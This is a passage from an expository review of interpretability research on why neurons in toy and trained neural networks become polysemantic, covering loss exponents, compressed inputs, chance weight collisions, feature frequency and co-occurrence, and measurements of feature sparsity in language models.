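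Making features rarer doesn't help, because it only increases the proportion of nonempty inputs that have a single active feature. Sharing neurons probably works less well on inputs with several active features, because a negative feature can turn off a neuron that a positive feature would otherwise activate.

Other exponents break the tie. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the relevant bound: if a linear readout returns 1 for every active feature, its mean squared interference on the other outputs is at least

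(N − D) / (D(N − 1)).

For 100 features and 50 neurons this is 1/99, or an interference of about 0.1 on each of the other 99 outputs. If the readout returns g instead of 1, the interference shrinks in proportion. Spread evenly, it gives a total error per active feature, with exponent r, of

(1 − g)^r + 99(0.1005g)^r.

Serving half the features gives an average error of 0.5 at every exponent, because half the features have no error and the other half have an error of 1.

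| Exponent r | Serving half the features | Sharing, at best | Best output g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.82 |

The two solutions tie at an exponent of 2, and sharing is better at any higher exponent. The calculation also predicts that the network trained on fourth powers outputs about 0.82 for an input of 1, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured an average of about 0.81. The trained network gained less than the ideal in the table, as expected, since about 60% of its inputs had two or more active features and its interference was not perfectly even.

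Borobia and colleagues found the same effect of the loss in a larger set of experiments, training 400 small networks on one family of tasks with four widths, two ratios of features to neurons and two levels of sparsity. They measured the interference left by the best linear readout. With fourth powers, it was within 0.02% of the minimum. With squared error, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum, as expected if the networks barely represented some features. Random directions also come very close to the minimum, so the result shows that the networks represented features evenly, not that they found a clever arrangement.

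The ReLU task is a counterexample to the claim that sparse inputs alone make neurons polysemantic. The features were sparse and outnumbered the neurons two to one, but under squared error the network dropped half of them and could give each of the rest its own neuron. Whether features shared neurons depended on the loss function. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared exponents at only one value of p, so their comparison doesn't show whether sharing neurons also requires sparse inputs.

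### Why absolute values gave a different result

Elhage and colleagues also used squared error, but their network did share neurons between features. Lower activation probabilities don't explain the difference, because some of their neurons were already highly polysemantic at p = 0.03, when features were more common than in the ReLU task. Unequal importance doesn't seem to explain it either, because with a linear readout and one active feature, no solution to the ReLU task does better than computing only the most important features.

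The output ReLU is the most likely cause. With it, the outputs are no longer limited to D dimensions, so the N − D bound doesn't apply. The network can also push interference below zero, where it adds nothing to the loss, as the inhibiting neurons did. In the ReLU task, by contrast, the readout was linear, and a negative error added as much to the loss as a positive one.

The number of neurons each function needs may also contribute. Dedicated circuits for absolute values use two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons cover 20 of the 100 features and leave out 80. If all features were equally important, the bound for a linear readout would allow a total error as low as that from leaving out only 60. Some kinds of sharing might therefore reduce squared error even without an output ReLU, whereas dedicated neurons in the ReLU task already reach the bound.

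Removing the output ReLU from the absolute-value network while keeping squared error would help separate these explanations. Adding an output ReLU to the ReLU task would be less informative, because the output units could then compute ReLU(x) themselves and the hidden layer would only have to store x.

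## When sparser inputs give more dedicated neurons, and when mixing has another cause

In every experiment so far where sparse inputs made ReLU neurons more polysemantic, the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with more than enough neurons to do so. They found more monosemantic neurons as they made the features rarer, down to an activation probability p of about 1/32.

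### Unmixing a compressed input

The main task is to undo a compression. Each input has N = 512 features. Each feature is active with probability p, usually 1/64, so an average input has eight active features, whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 features into D = 64 numbers, which are the network's only input. The network has one layer of ReLU neurons with biases, usually 1,024 of them, followed by a linear readout that has to recover all 512 features. The loss is the squared error.

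The features therefore overlap before they reach the neurons. Training can't change those overlaps, only how the neurons respond to the mixture.

To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues activate each feature alone at value 1, then divide the neuron's largest response by the sum of its positive responses. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores about 0.002. They call a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. The threshold is strict, since a neuron fails if its responses to all the other features add up to just 0.2% of its main response. But a neuron that passes may still fire by mistake when several other features are active at once, because the score uses only one-feature inputs.

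### Equal losses from different neurons

Changing only the learning rate, the size of each training step, produced networks with the same loss but very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those fired for most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

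So the loss did not determine how polysemantic the neurons were. Jermyn and colleagues lean towards thinking that the solutions are separate minima, because if a path of equal loss connected them, they would probably have kept drifting after the loss levelled off.

Monosemantic neurons have moderately negative biases, which stop them from firing when interference produces a small false reading, while polysemantic neurons have positive biases. This suggested steering training by starting the biases near −1. With biases this low, no neuron fires and the network can't learn, so the researchers slowly shrank them towards zero until neurons began to fire, and stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. Networks that started this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

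Jermyn and colleagues also worked out how the most monosemantic networks recover features. At p = 1/64, a dedicated neuron contributes nothing until its feature's value reaches about 0.4, because smaller readings are probably interference. Some features have a second neuron, which makes the output more accurate at high values. At p = 1/256, where interference is rarer, the cut-off is about 0.3.

Even these networks, which have 64 input dimensions, keep a band of about 65 polysemantic neurons. With 32 and 128 input dimensions, the bands had 33 and 130 neurons. Together these neurons act as a linear map that raises each output slightly in proportion to its feature's value. A linear map from 64 numbers has rank at most 64, so many more neurons of this kind would add nothing. Although the network has plenty of other neurons, these respond to many features because their function is to adjust every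 output at once. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what the polysemantic neurons do in the networks where they dominate.

### How sparsity makes features separable

The sparsity experiments used 1,024 neurons with negative initial biases. The number of monosemantic neurons peaked near p = 1/32 and fell as features became denser. Almost none remained once p reached about 1/4, or 128 active features per input.

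Dense inputs are a problem because interference grows with the number of active features. Projecting the 64 numbers onto a feature's compressed direction gives the feature's value plus interference from the other active features. Two random directions in D = 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, and a uniform value has a mean square of 1/3. With s active features, the root-mean-square interference is therefore about √(s/(3D)), which agrees with the noise formula for the large storage networks of Cowsik and colleagues.

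| p | Active features (average) | Typical interference | Monosemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 2 | 0.10 | Fewer, unless the biases shrink slowly |
| 1/64 | 8 | 0.20 | Many |
| 1/32 | 16 | 0.29 | Peak |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.58 | Falling |
| 1/4 | 128 | 0.82 | Almost none |

An active feature has an average value of 0.5. With eight active features, a cut-off of 0.4 is twice the typical interference, so a dedicated neuron can filter out most false readings and still detect its feature more than half the time. With 128 active features, the interference is usually larger than the feature's value, and no cut-off can separate the two.

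Jermyn and colleagues explain the change through compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. Exact recovery requires D to be at least on the order of s log(N/s). This expression is 55 at p = 1/32 and 89 at p = 1/16, so 64 dimensions would stop being enough just after the observed peak if the constant factor were 1. That agreement may be luck, since the theory does not specify the constant. Jermyn and colleagues predict only that recovery should change from exact to approximate around s = D. The decoders that Shi and colleagues list as achieving this scaling solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single ReLU layer may not be able to reproduce. In the trained networks, the change was gradual, with no sharp transition near s = D.

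The drop in monosemantic neurons below p = 1/32 seems to have a different cause. Because very rare features appear so seldom, the starting biases have mostly shrunk before the network learns them, and training then settles in a more polysemantic solution. When the researchers shrank the biases more slowly, they got more monosemantic neurons at these sparsities. They expect that even slower shrinking and longer training would remove the drop altogether, although this extrapolates from four rates of shrinking.

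Sparsity alone was not enough to produce dedicated neurons. At p = 1/64, networks that started from zero biases and trained at a low learning rate had many polysemantic neurons, although a monosemantic solution with the same loss existed.

Active values were uniformly distributed throughout, so kurtosis rose whenever p fell. The interference formula suggests that heavier tails at a fixed p would make features harder to isolate. With eight active features and a cut-off at twice the typical interference, about 41% of uniform active values fall below the cut-off, compared with about 63% of exponential ones. But the missed values are small, so they matter less to a squared-error loss.

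### Unequal frequencies and wider layers

Jermyn and colleagues repeated several experiments with activation probabilities proportional to 1/i^1.1, where i is the feature's rank, to imitate Zipf's law. Higher learning rates again gave more monosemantic neurons at the same loss, and negative starting biases again worked at every learning rate.

The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had visibly stopped falling, especially in the widest networks. The researchers suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, each of which gains its own neuron but barely affects the loss. If so, a network whose training stops when the loss levels off will have fewer monosemantic neurons than it would with longer training.

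Adding neurons also helped. When all features were equally common (p = 1/64), the loss fell until the layer had 512 neurons, one per feature, and then hardly changed. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after that, although their share of the layer peaked at 512.

The network's width also affected whether monosemanticity raised the loss. Starting the biases at negative values instead of zero made no visible difference to the final loss with 128 neurons or fewer, raised it slightly with 256 to 512, and lowered it with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that networks become polysemantic when they have too few neurons for the task.

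Wider layers need more computation. The researchers tried to reduce this by keeping only a random subset of the connections, but this raised the loss so much that fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation.

### Why the trend reverses

In the hidden-ReLU experiment of Elhage and colleagues, sparser features led to more polysemantic neurons. Each feature was a separate input, but there were twice as many features as neurons, and sparsity reduced the interference between features that shared a neuron. The network of Jermyn and colleagues has two neurons per feature, but its inputs are already mixtures of features. A dedicated neuron has to pick one feature out of the mixture, which it can do only if few others are active.

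Sparsity favors sharing neurons only when neurons are scarce. With enough neurons and an uncompressed input, dedicated neurons make no error however rare or common the features are, so sharing can't reduce the loss. If there are enough neurons but the input is compressed, dedicated neurons work only when the features are sparse.

Both groups trained networks to compute absolute values, which provides a partial check. Elhage and colleagues had 40 neurons for 100 features, and at p = 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic. Jermyn and colleagues had 2,048 neurons for 512 features with a compressed input, and their more monosemantic networks had lower loss. Negative starting biases alone did not reliably lead to those solutions. Training also needed a high learning rate or biases that shrank more slowly, probably because this task takes longer to learn. These runs all used p = 1/64, so they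 support the role of neuron supply but don't show a trend with sparsity.

It is less clear what happens when the input is compressed and there are too few neurons. Jermyn and colleagues varied p only with 1,024 neurons, and varied the number of neurons only at p = 1/64. At that sparsity, negative starting biases made a large fraction of neurons monosemantic even when features outnumbered neurons, so a shortage of neurons does not force every neuron to mix features.

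Both trends can occur in the same network. In the storage model, features share hidden dimensions more as they become sparser, yet each output unit is a ReLU dedicated to one feature, often with a negative bias. The dedicated neurons that Jermyn and colleagues describe serve much the same function as these output units. A narrow layer can therefore mix features more as they become sparser, while a wide layer after it separates them more cleanly.

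### Chance collisions

Neurons can also become polysemantic even when every feature could have its own neuron and sharing brings no benefit. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. It arises when two features happen to start with their largest weights on the same neuron and training strengthens both.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the work, demonstrates this in the storage model with no biases and at least as many neurons as features (D ≥ N). Every input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The hidden layer is linear, so the feature directions could rotate freely if not for an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the neurons' absolute activations to the loss. A direction of length 1 has a penalty of λ if it lies along one neuron's axis and λ√D if it is spread evenly over all D neurons, so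 the penalty favours using a single neuron.

Training reaches such a solution through competition among the weights. Ignoring interference and constant factors, the absolute value of a weight w in feature i's direction changes at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|w| − λ.

The first term is proportional to the weight and the second is the same for all weights. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As fewer weights remain, the direction's length approaches 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight is left. This takes time of order 1/λ, and the remaining weight is usually the one that was largest at the start.

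Any two features have a 1/D chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is about N²/(2D). In half of them the two weights have the same sign. Each feature then causes a false reading of the other, and training soon drives at least one of the weights to zero. In the other half the signs differ, and the features form an antipodal pair. The output ReLU removes all the interference, so nothing pushes the features apart. This predicts about

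N²/(4D)

polysemantic neurons.

With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. In experiments across this range, the counts followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. With 4,096 neurons, a few pairs of features still share a neuron even though more than 3,800 neurons represent no feature. The network would need more than N²/4 = 16,384 neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons below one, so widening the layer is a poor way to eliminate them here.

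More training would not help either, because on inputs with a single feature, an antipodal pair has the same reconstruction error and L1 penalty as two dedicated neurons.

That depends on the features never occurring together. A commenter on the report predicted that if features were active independently and often enough, polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero. One of the researchers agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely coincide. If the features sometimes occur together, training has a reason to separate an antipodal pair, since two dedicated neurons make no error. But in the two-feature calculation, the pair's error was tiny when features were rare. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that regularisation or the randomness of training can outweigh such a weak incentive. Sparsity can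 therefore preserve accidental mixing that it did not cause.

Jermyn and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect, in which an L1 penalty could make networks about as monosemantic as negative starting biases did. Their hidden neurons were ReLUs, which can't represent one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones. The penalty also reduces mixing in the linear hidden layer, where nearly every neuron would otherwise respond to every feature, but it doesn't separate the antipodal pairs.

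Since these pairs result from the random initialization, a change in training might remove them. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a shared neuron, halving both copies' outgoing weights, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. In the toy model, each attempt would probably separate only about half the pairs, because two features that end up on the same copy still don't increase the loss.

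The remedy for polysemanticity depends on its cause, and observing that a neuron is polysemantic is not enough to identify that cause. Shi and colleagues point out that showing a layer represents more features than it has dimensions requires counting the features that can be recovered from it. We don't yet know how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

### The shape of the noise

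Lecomte and colleagues also identify noise in the neurons as a cause of incidental polysemanticity. In the same storage model, the shape of the noise distribution matters. Suppose there is no L1 penalty, but every hidden neuron has independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². If a feature's direction has length 1, the noise on its output has variance σ² however many neurons carry the feature. Gaussian noise of this kind has the same distribution after any rotation, so only non-Gaussian noise can favour the neuron axes.

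If the noise on each neuron has kurtosis κ_noise, the noise on output i has kurtosis

3 + (κ_noise − 3) Σₖ wᵢₖ⁴,

where wᵢₖ is feature i's weight on neuron k. The sum is 1 when a single neuron carries the feature, so the noise keeps its original shape. It is 1/D when the feature is spread evenly over all the neurons, which makes the noise nearly Gaussian.

This difference affects the loss when another feature pushes an output below zero, because only noise larger than that push gets past the ReLU. With a push of −σ, if the noise on each neuron is always +σ or −σ (kurtosis 1), a feature on one neuron has no error, while a feature spread over many neurons has an expected squared error of about 0.075σ². If the noise instead follows a Laplace distribution (kurtosis 6), the feature on one neuron has the larger error, about 0.12σ². Light-tailed noise therefore favours placing each feature on one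 neuron, where chance collisions can occur, and heavy-tailed noise favours spreading features out. Positive overlaps have the opposite effect, but training drives them towards zero early on.

Kurtosis in this calculation refers to the noise. The features and their kurtosis κ stay fixed, so the result is not evidence about whether heavy-tailed features share neurons.

Noise in a network's inputs can also make its neurons more specialised. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training with noise led to neurons that fire sparsely and specialise in high-variance features of the data. According to Schaeffer, sparsity increased across many tasks, datasets and architectures. Even Gaussian noise could have this effect when the hidden neurons are ReLUs, because the activation function already singles out the neuron axes.

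## Features that differ in frequency or occur together

Most of the toy models so far give every feature the same activation probability and draw the features independently. But in text, some words are thousands of times more common than others, and words like "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear near each other. Unequal frequencies affect which features a network stores, and co-occurrence affects which of them share dimensions.

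### Rarity at a fixed amplitude

In the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues, every feature has variance 1, so a rarer feature must take larger values when it is active. If the active values stay the same size instead, making a feature rarer still raises its kurtosis, which favours sharing, but dropping the feature then adds less to the loss.

Suppose a feature is active with probability p, and is +1 or −1 with equal chance when active. Its variance is p and its kurtosis is 1/p. If we rescale it to variance 1, its original square is p times the new square, so its importance in the formulas for the quadratic network is p. Those formulas still hold when features differ in kurtosis, because each feature has its own term in the loss. They give the following marginal returns on capacity.

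| p | κ | Importance | Return at zero capacity | Return at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |

At zero capacity the two effects nearly cancel, and the return is (1 − p)²/2, which is close to 1/2 for any rare feature. At full capacity the return is 2p², which falls steeply as the feature becomes rarer. A rare feature should therefore get some capacity, but not much. For example, with six features in three dimensions, five with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.01, the best allocation gives each common feature 0.59 of a dimension and the rare one 0.05. The rare feature's share still removes 72% of the error that dropping it would cause, compared with 87% for each common feature.

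The storage model of Elhage and colleagues gives a similar answer for an antipodal pair. Suppose feature 1 has a dimension of its own, and the network can either ignore a rarer feature 2 or store it in the opposite direction. With active values uniform between 0 and 1, storing it saves p₂/3 − p₂²/4 and adds an error of p₁p₂/3. Both amounts are roughly proportional to p₂, so the rarity of feature 2 hardly matters. Sharing is better whenever

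p₁ + ¾p₂ < 1.

By these calculations, a network should represent a rare feature rather than drop it, but only if the features fit into antipodal pairs.

### The pentagon and the rare feature

Elhage and colleagues trained the storage model with five equally important features in two dimensions. When all five had p = 0.05, the best solution was a regular pentagon. They then varied the frequency of one feature and kept the other four at 0.05. The other features moved away from it as it became more common and towards it as it became rarer.

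Once one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution jumped from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature not stored at all. The jump occurs where the loss of the pairs falls below that of the pentagon. Gradient descent had trouble moving from one shape to the other, so a single run could easily have ended in the wrong one. The researchers therefore trained each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

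At the jump, the rare feature has p = 0.02 and a kurtosis of about 88, compared with about 34 for the others. The network therefore drops the feature with the heaviest tail, which the quadratic network would have kept.

The difference comes from positive overlap. Adding a rare feature to an antipodal pair creates error that shrinks with the feature's frequency. In a pentagon, the rare feature's two neighbours push up its output whenever they are active, however rarely that feature occurs. The negative biases and longer directions that suppress these false outputs also distort the common features. Part of the error therefore stays the same as the feature gets rarer, while the benefit of storing it keeps falling.

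A rough calculation from the losses quoted earlier suggests that, if every input had exactly one active feature, the pentagon would remain the better solution until the rare feature was at least 4.4 times rarer than the others. The switch happens sooner in the experiment, probably because some inputs have two active features, and the pentagon handles many of those combinations badly.

Large networks also drop rare features first. *Emergent phases of superposition* describes networks trained on 10,000 features whose frequencies fall as a power law of their rank. In one set of runs, the most common feature was about six times as frequent as the rarest, and ten features were active on an average input. Narrow networks mainly stored the more common features, and the rarest were stored last as width increased. Compared with equal frequencies, storing every feature therefore took a wider network,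 but the loss was lower because common features had more room and less interference.

### Power-law frequencies

Liu and colleagues mostly studied steeper power laws, pᵢ ∝ 1/i^α. Their toy model is meant to explain a neural scaling law, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model grows. It has the same architecture as the storage model, usually with an average of one active feature per input.

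Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of sharing through weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With enough decay, the network stored mainly the most common features, roughly as many as it had dimensions. They called this weak superposition. Reversing the rule so that it pulled the length of every feature direction towards 1 made the network store all the features with overlaps, which they called strong superposition. This worked for a wide range of α. The same data could produce either regime, so feature frequencies alone did not determine how many features shared dimensions.

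In the weak regime, the loss comes almost entirely from ignored features. Active values are uniform between 0 and 2, with a mean square of 4/3, so

L ≈ (4/3) × (the sum of pᵢ over the ignored features).

If the network stores the top D features and α is above 1, this sum is roughly proportional to 1/D^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

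In the strong regime, the loss comes from interference. When directions far outnumber dimensions, their average squared overlap cannot be much below 1/D, and the common features in the trained networks were close to that limit. The loss then falls in proportion to 1/D, so doubling the width halves it. In networks with 10,240 features, the fitted exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fell linearly.

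For very steep power laws, with α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster, roughly as 1/D^(2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues explain that only about D²/2 directions can keep their overlaps as small as 1/√D. The remaining, rarer features overlap more, and their combined frequency determines the loss. Liu and colleagues could explain the two extremes this way, but they could not derive where the transition between them occurs.

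### The comparison with language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature, and took the token's row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. This matrix converts the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token.

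Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1. The vocabulary was much larger than the width, and every token had a direction of substantial length, so the directions had to overlap. Their mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/D. The researchers then fitted the models' losses on four text collections with the formula

L = C/D^a + constant,

using the same C and a throughout and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. This is near the toy model's value of 1 for strong superposition, although 1 lies outside the stated error. It is far from the prediction for weak superposition, where token frequencies with α = 1 would make the loss fall only logarithmically.

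The result supports the idea that these models store tokens with overlapping directions, but it provides little evidence about whether heavy-tailed features cause the overlap. In the toy model, the strong regime gives an exponent near 1 for many frequency distributions, so a matching exponent in the language models does not show that a particular distribution mattered. The language models all learned from text with similar token statistics, and the comparison did not vary the frequency or kurtosis of any feature. Random directions would also give a mean squared overlap of 1/D.

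Tokens are convenient because their directions can be read from the output matrix, but they may not be the features the model uses internally. The comparison also excludes neurons, because the output matrix acts on a part of the model where no activation function singles out individual neurons.

The fit also does not isolate the effect of width, because larger models usually have more layers too, and some of the loss comes from the processing in those layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but their explanation of the exponent requires the loss from processing to shrink at about the same rate as the loss from overlapping directions, and they did not measure whether it does.

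### What co-occurrence does to a pair

Only one next token is correct at each position, so tokens treated as features never occur together, whereas the toy model's features are independent. This difference can completely change the best arrangement, as the two-feature storage model shows.

Let both features have activation probability p, with active values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and let q be the probability that both are active. If the features are independent, q = p². The earlier error of p²/3 for an antipodal pair becomes q/3. The network can also merge the features in a single direction, as McGrath found for dense features, with an expected squared error of

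p/3 − q/4.

For p = 0.1, the two arrangements compare as follows with storing one feature and ignoring the other.

| When one feature is active, the other is active | Antipodal pair | Merged | One ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| 10% of the time (independent) | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 50% of the time | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| Always | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.031 |

The pair is better than merging when q/p, the chance that one feature is active given that the other is, is below 4/7. For independent features this chance equals p, which gives the threshold of p = 4/7 found earlier. The original threshold was therefore a limit on how often the features occur together, and rarity mattered because rare independent features seldom occur together. Every row of the table has the same p and a kurtosis of about 16.3, yet the best arrangement changes from opposite directions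 to a single shared direction.

### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

Results from larger versions of the experiment match this calculation. Elhage and colleagues grouped features into sets. In a correlated set, all the features are active or inactive together, although their values vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

With two sets of two features in two dimensions, the network stored features from the same set in opposite directions when they were anticorrelated. When they were correlated, it stored them at right angles, so each feature was opposite one from the other set. If p = 0.1 and the sets are independent, placing correlated features opposite each other would give a total error of about 0.067. Placing each feature opposite one from the other set reduces the error to about 0.0067, because the two sets are both active on only 1%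 of inputs.

A network with 20 features in ten dimensions showed the same pattern. The features formed two sets of ten, and those within each set tended to occur together. Their directions were nearly at right angles, so they barely interfered with one another.

Two dimensions are too few to keep the partners in three correlated pairs all at right angles. When p was about 0.05 or less, the six directions formed a hexagon with correlated partners side by side. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one at a time, with one merged at p between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three above about 0.25. A merged pair is stored as its principal component, (a + b)/√2, the combination that varies most, and the difference between a and b is lost. Correlated features therefore tended to merge unless they were sparse enough to stay distinguishable.

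Correlation between inputs also makes the arrangement of features more repeatable. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks with a narrow middle layer to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged the class directions very differently. When inputs belonging to two classes always occurred together, the directions for those classes ended up at right angles, but the rest of the arrangement varied. When co-occurrence followed a cycle through all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical across starts.

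The researchers also tested whether small input changes that fooled one network would fool another. These changes exploit the overlaps between directions, so they should work on both networks only if the overlaps are similar. They fooled the second network 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with paired inputs and 98% with the cycle.

### When overlap improves the reconstruction

When features are correlated, one feature's contribution to another's output can be useful, whereas in the earlier cases it was an error to avoid or filter out. If two features always have equal values, a single dimension can store both exactly, even with a linear readout. Each feature's direction has length 1/√2, so each output receives half its value from its own feature and half from the other.

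Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a general version of this argument. The best linear network projects the input onto its top D principal components. If all the variation in the data lies within D dimensions, the reconstruction is exact, and the other features contribute

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

to output i after centring. This is precisely the part of the signal that feature i's own direction fails to supply. The argument depends only on variances and covariances, so dimensions can be shared in this way whatever the kurtosis of the features, including below 3. The earlier result that a linear network gains nothing by sharing assumed uncorrelated features.

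To test this with realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the storage model on text from Wikipedia. They removed very common words, such as prepositions, and used the 10,000 most frequent remaining words as features. Each feature was 1 if its word appeared in a passage and 0 otherwise. The features were therefore known, as in other toy models, but their frequencies and co-occurrences came from real text.

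The network used context to reconstruct the word "Beatles". It barely reconstructed the word when no other word was active. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction, because names such as those of the band members raised its output. A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false readings in similar passages without the word, so the two mechanisms can work together on the same feature.

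The directions for the months formed a circle that reflected how often the months occur together. January, for example, appears with December and February more often than with August. The direction for "Christmas" lay near the one for "December", so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". A linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the months, although no month's direction was at right angles to all the others. By this test, the months did not need the ReLU, unlike the rare independent features in the original model.

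The number of dimensions affected which mechanism the network used. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. Those with six to ten used antipodal pairs, and with 12 dimensions each feature had its own dimension. On the Wikipedia text, clusters of related words were distinct in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but adding weight decay restored them. Weight decay penalises long directions, so it favours projecting onto D components, which takes a total squared length of D, over storing N features separately and filtering the interference, which takes about N.

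Word frequency also affected whether a linear readout was enough. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout to reach that threshold. Prieto and colleagues have no full theory of when each mechanism dominates, and they tested only networks that use the same weights for storage and readout.

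A neuron that responds to both "December" and "Christmas" might not count as polysemantic, because the words are related. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, from features that share dimensions because they are related, such as the days of the week. Methods that undo the first kind of sharing could discard useful structure if applied to the second.

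Such structure can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, with no correlations between cities in the training data. The network learned two coordinates and represented each city as a combination of them, so the representations formed a map. Someone who counted the 1,000 cities as separate features would conclude that the features shared dimensions, even though the two coordinates did not need to share any.

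### How far sparsity or kurtosis can predict shared neurons

Activation probability and kurtosis each describe a single feature, so neither can predict which features will share dimensions. At best, they predict how much sharing to expect among independent features of similar frequency and importance. When frequencies differ, a feature's rank among the others also matters, and the pentagon experiment shows that the rarest feature may not be stored at all. Predicting which features share dimensions also requires knowing how often they occur together, and even that is not enough, because changing the weight decay can alter the arrangement on the same data.

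Frequency may be more useful for predicting which features avoid sharing a neuron. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) proposes a model in which the importance of features follows a power law and isolating a feature has diminishing returns. In this model, the best allocation gives the most important features neurons mostly to themselves and leaves the less important ones sharing. If features have similar values when active, the more frequent ones contribute more to the loss, so they should share less. Elhage and colleagues' hidden-ReLU experiment showed that more important features shared less, though Jermyn and colleagues' results suggest that this pattern depends on a shortage of neurons.

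In the same model, the less important features form mixtures that differ between networks. This is compatible with the finding that correlations make the arrangement of features repeatable, because Stevinson and colleagues compared only the angles between directions, and two networks with the same angles can still have neurons that mix different features.

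## Evidence from trained language and vision models

Nobody has a complete list of the features of a language model trained on ordinary text, so researchers have to estimate the features from the model's activations and then measure how sparse those estimated features are.

To test whether sparser inputs make neurons more polysemantic, researchers would have to change the sparsity of the features, hold everything else fixed and compare the resulting neurons. Studies of trained models have mostly looked at one model at a time, or at several models trained on the same data. These studies can show that features look sparse and that polysemantic neurons appear where the toy models predict them, but not that sparsity made the neurons polysemantic.

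### How many features are active at once

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) was an early attempt to measure sparsity. It used sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field had applied to images. Sparse coding searches for a dictionary of directions such that a weighted sum of a few of them reproduces each activation vector. The weights, or coefficients, can't be negative, and a penalty proportional to their sum pushes most of them to zero.

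On synthetic data, counting the nonzero coefficients overestimated the number of active features. A better metric was the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one. With this metric, three equally strong features count as 3, and if one of them is only half as strong as the others, they count as 2.5. A variant called the normalised loss adds a penalty for the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reproduce.

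Deng and colleagues checked both metrics on synthetic activations made from 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions. The metrics stayed close to the true number of active features, weighted by strength, up to about 20. Beyond that they levelled off, so only values well below 20 are informative.

They also made three control datasets without sparse features. The first was Gaussian. The second set every coordinate to a positive or negative constant at random. The third gave each vector a random direction and a length drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. Both metrics separated the sparse data from all three controls, so having some extremely long activation vectors is not enough to make a dataset score as sparse. The simple count of nonzero coefficients did not reliably separate the sparse data from the heavy-tailed control.

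But when features far outnumber dimensions, their sum starts to look Gaussian even if each feature is rare, and the metrics may then fail. Deng and colleagues tested no more than eight features per dimension.

For the token embeddings of small BERT, TinyStories and GPT models, the normalised loss was far below its value for Gaussian data and within the range where this metric had been accurate. The estimated number of active features grew more slowly than the embedding size. In four BERT models given Wikipedia abstracts, every layer was sparse by the same metric, and the embedding layer was the sparsest. Activity became denser over the next layers and sparser again near the end.

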